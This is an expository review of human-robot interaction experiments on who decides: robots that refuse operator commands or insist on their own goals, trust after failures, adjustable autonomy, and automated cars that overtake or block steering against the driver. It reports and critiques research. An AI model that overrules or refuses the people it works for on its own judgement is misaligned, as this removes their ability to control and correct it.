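Unlike the obedient robot, the autonomous one acted when the student was silent and could refuse a command. The first difference alone could explain the whole improvement in transmissions. A robot that looked for a good spot whenever it had no orders, but always obeyed the orders it got, might have done just as well, but Schermerhorn and Scheutz did not test one. Their experiment is good evidence for letting a robot act when its operator is silent, but much weaker evidence on whether the robot or the operator should prevail when they conflict.

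The ratings also reflect the mission's success. Students knew the transmission was essential, and most of their runs with the obedient robot failed. They may have liked the autonomous robot because it rescued the mission, and merely tolerated its refusals. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) found a similar pattern in people who guided a robot along a set path. They trusted the robot more when it had more control, but they also followed the path much more accurately then. Those who struggled to follow it trusted the robot less.

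Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned follow-ups with a physical robot and with a voice that expressed urgency, which they thought might make the robot's independence easier to understand and accept. They also warned that people might be much less comfortable with disobedience from a robot in the same room. The students had seen only a shape on a screen, and a refusal delayed them by a few seconds in a game, whereas a car that resists its driver's steering could injure someone.

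People can also prefer to give up authority before the work starts. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people assembled Lego kits with a mobile robot and a human assistant. Either the participant assigned all the tasks, or the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything. Planning and assembly together took an average of 897 seconds when the participant assigned all the tasks, 672 when they shared the job, and 550 when the robot did it. More than 80% of the difference between full participant control and full robot control was planning time, which people might have reduced with practice. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, although the researchers had expected them to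 prefer sharing. Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it. Like the planetary survey, the experiment gave the robot a job it was good at. But the robot never had to overrule a decision a participant had already made, and the participants, mostly students and young professionals, worked for a single session with no jobs at risk.

### Refusals that people notice

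The students in the planetary survey rated each robot only after three runs, so the ratings could have missed a brief loss of trust after a refusal. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked for ratings during the task. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

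Players rated their trust from 1 to 10. After the refusal, trust dropped from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop but seems to have helped trust recover.

A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed much less benefit from the explanation. Average scores started at just over 70 and fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the first decline as significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The explanation also gave players an excellent reason for the refusal, so the experiment can't show whether explaining a poor reason would have helped.

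Another paper with the same main title, *When Robots Say No* (2025), asked people to read short scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command. On a seven-point scale, the readers rated their trust in the robot at 2.8 when it complied, 6.1 when it refused out of concern for people, and 6.2 when it suggested a safer alternative. These readers could see that the command was unsafe, but operators usually believe their own commands are reasonable, so they may react to a refusal more like Webb and colleagues' players.

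### When the operator resists

A robot could also insist on its own choice only with people who are likely to change their minds. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 51 people who used a joystick to clear bottles from a table with a robot arm. The person might head for the left bottle even though it was, for example, too heavy and the right one was a better choice. The robot used the joystick input to infer what the person wanted, but the input did not move the arm directly, so a robot designed only to optimize the task would have ignored the person completely. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the robot for every step on which it seemed to be pursuing a different goal from the person.

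The robot also estimates the person's "adaptability", the probability that they switch to the robot's goal once they see what it is doing. In a made-up example, the right bottle is worth 10 points more than the left one, the arm needs eight steps to reach either, and each step of disagreement loses 2 points. Someone who never switches would disagree for all eight steps, losing 16 points, so the robot should go for the left bottle. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at each step would disagree for about two steps on average, losing 4 points, so the robot should insist on the right one. If the robot has to commit to one bottle at the start, it should insist on the right one whenever the chance of switching at each step is above about 14%. The real robot could change its plan as it learned about the person.

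Teams with this robot did better than teams whose robot always followed the person's preference, and trust remained high. A robot that always went for the better bottle performed best but lost people's trust. In the planetary survey, by contrast, students seemed happy with a robot that overruled them. This may be because the survey robot took over a chore they had little time for, while the arm overruled a choice people were actively making. Drivers in Inagaki and Sheridan's experiments were likewise more willing to let a car brake for them than to let it block a lane change.

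Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that the robot knew which bottle was better. Their method treats a refusal to switch as information about the person, not about the bottles. But an operator may keep pushing left because they can see that the bottle on the right is cracked. The robot would correctly give in, but it would also give in to someone who was just stubborn. An operator who saw the crack but was easily persuaded would end up with the cracked bottle.

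### When the robot is wrong

Schermerhorn and Scheutz recognised that their robot's goals were always right. They proposed a further experiment on "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's own decisions would harm the mission.

Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm experiment comes closer to such a test, because they made the robot predict the wrong object in half of the tasks. When the prediction was right, some participants followed the arm's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. People may therefore not notice being overruled as long as the robot does what they wanted anyway. This could also help explain the low disobedience ratings in the planetary survey.

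On hard tasks where the robot was wrong, some participants disliked aggressive help more strongly than the delay alone would explain. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases, but people may want a lower error rate than that before they are willing to use it. The participants could also regain control by resisting the robot. If operators can't do this, the robot's mistakes will be more serious, and it will have to be right more often to be worth using.

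A robot can also cause harm while pursuing its goals correctly, if its priorities differ from the operator's. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a human or robotic partner through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations restored people's belief in the partner's ability, but only the first also restored their belief in its goodwill and integrity. The results were similar for human and robotic partners.

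The participants in that mission gave the partner no order that it could disobey, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of a harmful refusal. But a robot that overrules its operator also makes a deliberate choice. If someone gets hurt as a result, the explanation that the robot put the mission first may convince the operator that it is competent but not that it acts in their interest.

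## Experiments that measure operators' trust over repeated use and after failures

An operator who regularly works with a robot sees it succeed and fail many times, and each experience can affect whether they leave it in charge next time. To study this, researchers have made robots fail at different moments and repeatedly asked the same operators how much they trusted the robot.

### Trust during a run

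The answer can depend on when researchers ask. In this made-up example, two operators rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each minute of a five-minute run:

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails early | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Robot fails late | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

A questionnaire at the end would record a 7 after the early failure and a 3 after the late one, although the operator who saw the early failure had less trust for four of the five minutes. Asking for an overall judgement doesn't fully solve this, because people tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience.

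Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, tested how the timing of failures affects operators. The robot's autonomy became unreliable for part of a run, and the timing varied between runs. Participants could switch between full autonomy and a mode in which they drove with the robot's help, although the researchers designed the scenarios to force some use of autonomy.

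The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the effect on trust became less apparent over time. But participants took longer to switch back to autonomy once it was reliable again than they had taken to switch away from it.

This delay may be sensible, because returning to autonomy too late only means some unnecessary driving, while leaving it too late may cause a collision. It is also harder to know when to return, because operators can watch the robot fail while it drives itself, but once they take over, they see much less of what it would have done. Under human-initiative control, a robot that has left a patch of dust may therefore stay in manual mode long after its scanner has recovered.

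Desai and colleagues also used regression to compare many possible influences on trust, and found that participants' trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This doesn't show that the actions caused the trust, because although taking over often may lower an operator's trust in the robot, an operator who already distrusts it will also take over more often.

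In a later experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) had operators report their trust while the robot was moving. Yanco, one of the researchers, describes the set-up in her slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people had to guide the robot along the correct path quickly and without hitting anything, and also do a camera task. Their pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and secondary tasks, so trusting the robot too much or too little could reduce it.

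Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or at the end, and questionnaires after the run masked the loss of trust that the early drops had caused. However, the charts in Yanco's slides summarise trust during a run by the area under the trust curve, and this measure can make early failures look worse. Suppose trust falls by 3 points during a ten-minute run and stays down. A fall after two minutes shrinks the area by 3 × 8 = 24, while a fall after eight minutes shrinks it by only 3 × 2 = 6. The early loss counts four times as much, even though trust fell by the same amount. To find out whether early failures do more damage, researchers would also have to compare how far trust falls after each failure and how quickly it recovers.

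Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it changes slowly. Other researchers use the word for a delay between a change in trust and a change in behaviour. Either delay can be dangerous when a robot starts to fail, because the operator may leave it in charge for too long. Together they could also explain why operators are slow to return to autonomy, since they must first regain trust and then act on it.

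### Showing operators the robot's confidence

Displaying a robot's confidence could help operators who are slow to notice that its reliability has changed. Desai and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 16 more people, eight for each of two kinds of indicator. According to Yanco, operators with this feedback chose better between the control modes, but their trust was no different. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, so Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing.

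An indicator can plausibly improve how operators rely on a robot without changing how much they trust it. An operator who is warned that the robot is struggling in a particular corridor knows when to take over, without necessarily changing their general opinion of the robot.

The evidence is weak, though. The people who received feedback averaged 22 years old and the 12 who did not averaged 37, so age or experience with similar interfaces may partly explain why they used the robot differently. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect on trust. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the same team wrote that status feedback can improve trust, though they also mentioned the extra workload.

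Unchanged trust may not be desirable either. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) argue that an operator's trust should ideally follow the robot's performance from moment to moment, and they propose ways to measure how closely it does. By this standard, trust that stays the same while the robot's reliability drops sharply is poorly calibrated, even if an indicator light gets the operator to take over in time.

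### Twenty operators over five runs

None of these experiments included software that could change the level of autonomy by itself. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues included it in their 2021 experiment, using the switching software from Birmingham. Ten people drove a simulated robot under human-initiative control, and ten others under mixed-initiative control. Each made the same trip to a victim and back five times and filled in the six-statement questionnaire after every run. The shape-comparison task and the laser noise from the earlier experiments each occurred once per run, for 30 seconds.

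The researchers reported the same runs in two papers. One covers trust, and the other, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, covers practice and performance. The table combines the two papers' averages for the first and fifth runs.

| First run → fifth run | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.35 → 4.55 | 4.60 → 4.90 |
| Trust in oneself (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 4.70 | 3.75 → 4.50 |
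| Shared understanding (1 to 5) | 4.25 → 4.70 | 4.15 → 4.80 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 290.8 → 280.1 | 291.5 → 281.6 |
| Switches between levels | 4.7 → 3.0 | 6.0 → 3.7 |
| Share of time in autonomy | 84% → 79% | 71% → 77% |

Trust in the robot averaged 4.39 under human-initiative control and 4.71 under mixed-initiative control over all five runs, but the difference was not significant. Trust in the robot, self-trust and shared understanding increased significantly from the first run to the fifth only under mixed-initiative control. Chiou and colleagues concluded that operators learn to trust a mixed-initiative robot as they become familiar with it.

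But trust increased almost as much under human-initiative control. After each run, the ten people in each group rated two statements about their trust in the robot, giving 20 answers per group. The average increase of 0.3 under mixed-initiative control means that these answers rose by a total of six points, compared with four under human-initiative control. The researchers did not test whether the two increases differed, and such a small gap could easily be due to chance. Trust also started near the top of the scale, which left little room for it to rise.

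The software also intervened very little by the end, averaging 0.6 switches in the fifth run, down from 1.3 in the first. The published average and spread for the fifth run imply that it switched once for six of the ten operators and never for the other four, who therefore rated a robot that had not intervened during that run. Their trust may reflect good navigation, their own practice or the knowledge that the software would step in if necessary, and the questionnaire did not distinguish between these explanations.

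Three people under mixed-initiative control rated their trust in the robot lower after the fourth run than after the third, a drop that a single questionnaire would have missed. Average trust, however, was highest after the fifth run. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the three may simply have had a few bad interactions.

### Practice and performance

The two groups were almost equally fast in the fifth run, and both were about ten seconds faster than in the first. Collisions were rare throughout, and workload did not differ significantly. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* therefore concludes that practice accounted for part of mixed-initiative control's advantage in the earlier simulation.

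The paper also reports that operators did better on the secondary task under mixed-initiative control, giving 8.5 correct answers in the fifth run, compared with 6.6 before they had driven the robot. It suggests that these operators had learned to leave the driving to the software. But they had started out worse at the task than the operators under human-initiative control, who gave 9.0 correct answers before driving and still did at least as well in the fifth run, with 9.4.

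Participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes and passed a driving test before the first run, but they were still improving an hour later. An experienced member of the research team completed the course in 273 seconds under human-initiative control and 272 seconds under mixed-initiative control. By the fifth run, participants had closed between half and two thirds of the gap between their first-run times and those of the experienced team member. Comparing control modes after one or two runs may therefore be a poor guide to how trained operators would perform.

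The expert also used autonomy less, about 60% of the time, while the participants used it over 75% of the time, even in their last run. He was only one person and drove the course once in each mode, but his runs suggest that the participants could have saved time by driving more of the route themselves, although they rated both the robot and themselves highly.

### Understanding, self-trust and locus of control

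Chiou and colleagues found that, under mixed-initiative control, operators who reported a better shared understanding with the robot finished faster (correlation −0.72) and switched autonomy levels less often (−0.66). Trust in the robot was not significantly correlated with completion time, workload or time in autonomy in either group. Knowing what the robot was about to do may therefore have helped operators more than trusting it. However, operators may also have reported a better understanding because their runs had gone smoothly.

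Under human-initiative control, operators who trusted themselves more reported a lower workload (−0.79). Chiou and colleagues suggest that confidence matters more when the operator gets no help with switching. They also note that the causation could run the other way, since people who find a task exhausting may lose confidence in their ability to do it.

The experiment also measured locus of control, a personality trait. People with a more internal locus believe more strongly that their own actions, rather than luck, fate or powerful others, determine what happens to them. Under human-initiative control, operators with a more internal locus trusted the robot less (correlation of −0.67). The correlation was not significant under mixed-initiative control. Chiou and colleagues argue that people who feel solely responsible for the outcome are reluctant to hand over control, so they never get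 the experience they need to trust the robot more.

The operators' behaviour does not support this explanation very well. Locus of control had no significant correlation with time in autonomy, and even under human-initiative control, operators left the robot driving itself 80% of the time, so they had plenty of opportunity to see how well it drove. None of the 20 operators had an external locus, so the experiment compared people with a fairly internal locus to people with a very internal one. In Takayama and colleagues' obstacle course, drivers with a more internal locus took much longer, but Chiou and colleagues found no link between locus of control and performance.

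The researchers examined about 50 correlations, all in groups of ten, and only four were significant. Two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the measures were related, so these four are better treated as ideas for a larger experiment than as established results.

### The robot's performance and the operator's own

The 2012 regression, in which trust depended more on operators' own actions, seems to conflict with the best-known summary of research on trust in robots, *A meta-analysis of factors affecting trust in human-robot interaction* (2011). According to Chiou and colleagues, Hancock, Billings and colleagues concluded in that paper that the robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate, influences trust most. Hancock and colleagues also called for more experiments on human factors, so their ranking may partly reflect what researchers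 had chosen to study.

Performance clearly affects trust when people only watch a robot. Schaefer (2016), in *Measuring Trust in Human Robot Interactions*, showed 81 students videos of a simulated military robot that monitored the back of a building and announced when it detected a person. In the first video, it announced all eight people who appeared. In the second, its announcements were 25% reliable. Trust rose after the first video, then fell below its original level after the second. The effect was very strong, but everyone saw the videos in this order, so the contrast may have made the fall larger.

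These students had no actions of their own to judge, and they learned little about the robot except how well it performed. An operator who can take over also affects how the run goes. If the robot heads for a wall and the operator stops it in time, the run may go well because the operator was alert. If the operator switches to manual too early, they never find out whether the robot would have managed. Reliability can therefore be the strongest influence on trust across studies even though operators with adjustable autonomy also judge the robot by how they coped with it.

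*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment drew conclusions about a robot's reliability before they had seen enough to support them. As an illustration, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 33% chance of failing exactly once in five attempts, and one that succeeds 70% of the time has a 36% chance. An operator who has seen one failure in five attempts therefore has almost no basis for telling which of the two they have.

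### Different kinds of failure

Failures with the same practical result can affect people's opinion of a robot differently. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the rubbish. Before each video, participants bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so the score ran from −5 to +5.

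The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. The table shows how much the average score changed after this video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
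| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success without any failure raised the score by 1.31. Violette and colleagues concluded that physical failures and freezing damage trust more than choosing the wrong object does. The evidence that the five failures differed in their effect is fairly weak, because the p-value of 0.034 rises to 0.068 after correction for the number of tests.

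Some participants also failed to recognise the wrong choices as failures. When the robot threw away the flask and left the bottle on the table, 42% thought it had completed the task. Others apparently gave the robot credit for moving the wrong object smoothly. This could be a serious problem in a search mission. Operators lose confidence at once in a robot that gets stuck in a doorway, but they may keep trusting one that leaves a victim behind because it drove smoothly to the wrong room and reported it as searched.

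Confidence recovered quickly. All participants then watched two more videos, both showing successes, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had seen only a failure in the first video had an average score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the others. This gap may reflect a reasonable difference in confidence rather than lingering distrust, since they had seen the robot succeed in two of three videos, while the others had seen it succeed in all three.

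Desai and colleagues' operators were slower to return to autonomy. The participants in the betting experiment had little to lose, did not control the robot, and saw it fail only once. They also had to watch the next attempt, so they always found out that the robot was working again. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that people who have lost trust in automation take longer to use it again when the risk is high.

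In an early experiment described in a review by Lewis and colleagues, John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators' trust in an automated process controller reached its lowest point only after six trials with continual faults. Trust then recovered gradually, even though the faults continued. The operators may have learned when to expect the faults and how to deal with them. Other studies in the review found that faults do not necessarily reduce trust if people know about them in advance. Telling operators that a robot cannot detect glass doors may therefore protect their trust in its other abilities better than letting them find out through a collision.

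### Inferring trust from behaviour

Asking operators about their trust every minute interrupts their work, and asking only after the run is too late for the robot to respond to a loss of trust. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate trust from what operators do. The regression models that Desai's team used can identify influences on trust but can't track it from moment to moment. Yanco, Desai and colleagues (2016) write in *Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems* that models that track changes over time need much more data. In one case, each participant had to operate a system for about four hours.

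*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a model that Xu developed with Gregory Dudek at McGill University. It estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot while watching it work and occasionally taking over. The model treats trust as a hidden quantity and assigns a probability to each possible value. It updates these probabilities using the robot's recent performance, the supervisor's takeovers and the supervisor's occasional reports of gaining or losing trust. It also learns separate settings for each person, since one supervisor may take over at the first sign of trouble and another only in an emergency.

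A simplified example with made-up numbers and only two levels of trust shows how such an update works. Suppose the model starts with an 80% probability that the supervisor's trust is high. A supervisor with high trust takes over in 10% of minutes, and one with low trust in 50%. If the supervisor takes over, the probability of high trust becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44.

If the next minute passes without a takeover, the trust estimate rises again to 0.59. The takeover would be much weaker evidence of distrust if the supervisor had another reason for it, such as a new destination missing from the robot's information.

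Xu reports that the model predicted trust more accurately than several existing techniques and could update its estimates in real time. Xu also built robots that responded when the model detected a loss of trust, for example by driving more conservatively, and found that these robots made teamwork more efficient in simulations and field trials. Slowing down is a good response if the supervisor has noticed a real problem, but it wastes time if the robot was driving well and the supervisor was only nervous. If the robot makes a mistake that the supervisor does not notice, trust stays high and nothing prompts the robot to change its behavior.

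Physical signals could supplement the record of takeovers. In *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025), people supervised a robot in person, and a combination of pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and gaze improved the detection of trust. These signals are available even when the supervisor does nothing, which is when a model based on takeovers has the least data. But a racing pulse can have causes other than distrust, particularly in a real emergency.

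Lewis and colleagues point out that many researchers have studied how reliability affects people's use of automation without measuring trust. A robot's estimate of its operator's trust is useful only if it helps predict when the operator will take over better than reliability alone does.

### High trust with poor performance

Higher trust did not consistently go with better performance in these experiments. Chiou and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two, although nearly everyone's trust was so high that a link would have been hard to detect. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that deliberately made it harder for operators to know what was happening around the robot.

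In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) found that operators with poor awareness used autonomy more, but performed worse even when the automation was reliable. According to the team's report on Grantome, reducing operators' awareness also increased their trust in the robot. An operator who can barely see may have little choice but to let the robot drive, and may also miss the mistakes that would otherwise lower their trust.

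People don't seem to expect this effect. In an earlier survey that Yanco and colleagues describe, 386 people watched videos of robots in a hallway and rated what would influence their trust. They rated reliability highest and put awareness of the robot's surroundings in the bottom third. An operator with a bad video link may therefore attribute their trust to the robot's reliability without realising how little of its behaviour they can see.

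This is also a problem for software that imitates operators' choices of autonomy level, as the Birmingham switcher does. If those operators had a poor display, they might have left the robot in autonomy because they could not see well enough to drive. The software would then have learned to leave the robot in autonomy even for operators who could see well enough.

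## Driving-simulator experiments on who decides in highly automated cars

Unlike the operator of a remote robot, who is somewhere safe, a driver sits inside the machine and may be hurt by its mistakes as well as their own. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so the driver may have little time to correct a mistake. A remote robot can usually stop and wait for instructions, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so a car can't always wait for a driver who doesn't respond.

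Drivers have some advantages over remote operators. They can turn their heads, feel the car move and grab the steering wheel without relying on a video link. But in a Level 3 car, they may be reading or playing a game when they need to take over.

Most experiments on this problem use simulators, because researchers can't stage near-collisions on public roads. Drivers know they can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may tolerate things there that would frighten them in traffic.

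### Four ways to overtake slow traffic

*Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of Sharing Decision and Control in Automated Driving* (Muslim, Liang and Itoh, 2020) compared four designs for an automated car that comes up behind slow traffic on a highway. In the first, drivers could take control and overtake, but the car gave them no help. In the second, the car asked the driver to take control and overtake. In the third, the car overtook by itself if the driver approved, and in the fourth, it overtook without approval. Drivers preferred the first two designs, but usability, driver engagement and driving performance were significantly better with the third.

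Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, give detailed results for 40 drivers who tried the same four designs in counterbalanced order. The researchers placed the designs at Levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. In the fourth design, the car announced that it would overtake in six seconds, and the driver could press a button to cancel. In each drive, the car slowed from 60 to 20 km/h behind a queue, while cars in the next lane passed at 60 km/h, ten seconds apart.

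| | No advice | Advises driver to overtake | Overtakes if driver approves | Overtakes unless driver cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the driver does nothing | Stays in lane | Stays in lane | Stays in lane | Overtakes |
| Drivers who took manual control | 36 | 37 | 2 | 12 |
| Lane changes by the driver | 34 | 37 | 2 | 9 |
| Lane changes by the car | – | – | 36 | 25 |
| Drivers who stayed in the slow lane | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
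| Average headway when changing lanes (seconds) | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Average time in automated mode (seconds) | 308 | 278 | 381 | 354 |

Headway is the time between the fronts of two cars passing the same point, here the automated car and a car in the fast lane. Nobody crashed, but all four average headways were far below the three seconds that Muslim and colleagues cite as the recommended minimum. The two designs that could change lanes by themselves had the shortest headways. If the car behind is travelling at 60 km/h with a headway of 0.47 seconds, the front bumpers are about 8 metres apart, which leaves only 3 or 4 metres between the cars.

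These short headways are probably better evidence about this particular software than about who should decide. The fast lane had ten-second gaps, so a well-timed lane change could have left several seconds on both sides. But the published rules for the automatic lane changes do not include waiting for a larger gap.

Asking drivers for approval did not fix the problem, because many approved without looking. Everyone who changed lanes by hand first checked the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds. With the third design, 11 drivers, nearly a third of those who approved, pressed the button without checking the mirror. With the fourth, six failed to check it before the car moved. A driver can therefore have the final say at Level 5 without making the lane change any safer.

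Muslim and colleagues report no significant difference in trust or acceptance between the third and fourth designs. They nevertheless concluded that drivers trusted and accepted the third more, which would support giving the human the final authority. Drivers trusted the fourth design significantly less than the first two, and they preferred either of the first two to the third or fourth for use on a real road.

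The drivers' behaviour is better evidence that they preferred approving to cancelling. Thirty-six drivers let the car overtake when it asked for permission, but only 25 did when it announced that it was about to overtake. Of the 15 who cancelled, 12 took control at once, and nine of those then overtook by hand. Those nine were willing to overtake, so they must have disliked the car's timing or the car doing it for them. Drivers complained that six seconds was too little time to decide while faster cars were coming past.

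The designs that drivers rated highest were also the ones they switched off most. Nearly everyone took over from the first car, although it never prompted them to. Drivers may have liked these designs because they enjoyed changing lanes themselves, or because a car that never changes lanes can't alarm them with a lane change.

Four drivers fell asleep at some point during automated driving. If the driver was asleep, the car would stay behind the queue under the first three designs but pull out into faster traffic under the fourth. Since waiting in the queue only loses time, the expected-loss rule gives little reason to treat silence as permission here.

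Regulators must also choose whether the driver or the car decides. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council warned that planned United Nations rules could let Level 2 cars in Europe change lanes without the driver's consent, although the driver would still be responsible for a collision. Mütze argued for a ban. Measurements of assisted lane changes by five types of production car suggest that such systems are mostly cautious, since four of the five moved more slowly than human drivers. But the lane changes could force cars behind to brake, and one system made a manoeuvre that the researchers classed as a hard challenge for the other vehicle.

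### Who starts the handover

A driver may take back the steering because the car asks or because they want to. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, compared these two kinds of takeover in a study of 16 people, who each did 12 trials in a single-screen simulator. In each trial, the car drove itself for five minutes while the person searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either a recorded voice asked them to take over, or they took over without being asked after completing 280 searches. The car continued to control the speed after the takeover.

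Drivers took over the steering by holding the wheel and pressing a button. Some handovers gave them full control at once. In others, the car either kept pulling strongly towards the middle of the lane or helped only if they were about to leave the lane. After 2, 7 or 15 seconds, the drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot.

| Average | Driver started the handover | Car started the handover |
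|---|---|---|
| Time to claim the steering (seconds) | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Steering effort against strong lane-keeping | 146 | 100 |
| Steering effort with weak or no help | 92 | 87 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 4.4 |

When the car kept a strong hold on the steering, drivers who had chosen to take over put in 46% more effort than drivers whom the car had asked to take over. The difference was not significant when the car gave weak or no help. Maggi and colleagues suggest that drivers may think authority belongs to whoever started the takeover. If so, the same steering force can feel like assistance when the car requested the takeover but like interference when the driver chose it.

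The voluntary takeovers were only partly the drivers' choice, because the researchers had set the number of searches in advance. Someone who takes over because they dislike what the car is doing might resist the car even more strongly. However, drivers took more time when nobody hurried them and held the wheel for longer before pressing the button, which may have helped them prepare.

Maggi and colleagues concluded that reducing the driver's authority after a voluntary takeover harms both performance and comfort, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither comfort ratings nor the car's lane position after the handover differed significantly between the two kinds of handover. The experiment mainly shows that conflict between the driver and the automation takes effort. The questionnaires on trust were inconclusive.

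During lane changes, drivers who had been back at the wheel for 15 seconds crashed half as often as those who had been back for two seconds, regardless of who had started the handover. The simulator's single screen made it hard to see the blind spot, so crash rates would probably be lower in a real car. Even so, if a car hands over control as soon as the driver asks, the driver may not yet know what is around them.

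Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe H-Mode, a design modelled on a rider guiding a horse, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*. Drivers choose the level of automation with a button or by how firmly they grip the controls. In normal driving, the software can only start changes towards less automation, which it does when it can no longer handle the situation. If a driver asks for more control while their hands are off the wheel, the car shows a warning and halts the change. In an emergency, drivers can still get most of the control back by steering, braking or accelerating hard.

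H-Mode thus lets the driver choose the level of automation but checks that they can act on that choice. Detecting hands on the wheel is a weak test, however. In Maggi and colleagues' study, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel when they took over the steering, and many still crashed two seconds later.

### Resisting or blocking a dangerous lane change

Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, used a simulator to compare three systems for avoiding a car in the driver's blind spot: a warning sound, soft protection (which stiffens the steering wheel), and hard protection (which ignores the driver's steering). Hard protection prevented collisions better than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

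The results for soft protection are less consistent. Itoh and Inagaki found that it improved safety, but a later comparison of the same three systems found it hardly better than the warning. The later result is plausible if most drivers who ignore a warning sound also keep turning the wheel when it stiffens. Inagaki and Sheridan had reported that drivers did not fully accept hard protection, though drivers could still have liked it at least as much as the alternatives.

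In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh report three further experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, that show how much the answer depends on what the car can detect. In the first, 24 drivers had a steering wheel that became much harder to turn, and 24 had a system that disconnected the wheel and steered for them. Both systems could detect a car in the blind spot, but not one approaching fast from behind or one ahead that suddenly braked.

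Drivers crashed in 39 of 96 tests with the resisting system and in 43 of 96 with the blocking one. The authority to overrule the driver did not help when the car could not detect the hazard. Muslim and Itoh attribute many of the collisions to drivers who overestimated what the systems could do.

For the second experiment, the researchers extended the detection range to cover all the hazards and tested four groups of ten drivers. One group had a new adaptive system. If the driver could see the other car, or it was approaching fast from behind, this system only stiffened the wheel. If the other car was in the blind spot, the system took over the steering.

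| System | Collisions in 40 tests |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 27 |
| Resists the driver | 10 |
| Adaptive | 5 |
| Blocks the driver | 0 |

With reliable detection, blocking prevented every collision, while a quarter of the tests with the resisting system ended in a collision. The order of the systems fits Itoh and Inagaki's result, but the gap between blocking and the adaptive system is uncertain because each driver did four tests, so two people could account for all five collisions. The simulator also favoured blocking, because drivers could not see into the blind spot, whereas in a real car they could have looked over their shoulder.

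Drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than the blocking one, even though the blocking one had a perfect record. They also turned the wheel further when the car had disconnected it than when the wheel resisted them. Muslim and Itoh took this as a sign that drivers understood the resisting system better, though a simpler explanation is that a stiff wheel is harder to turn.

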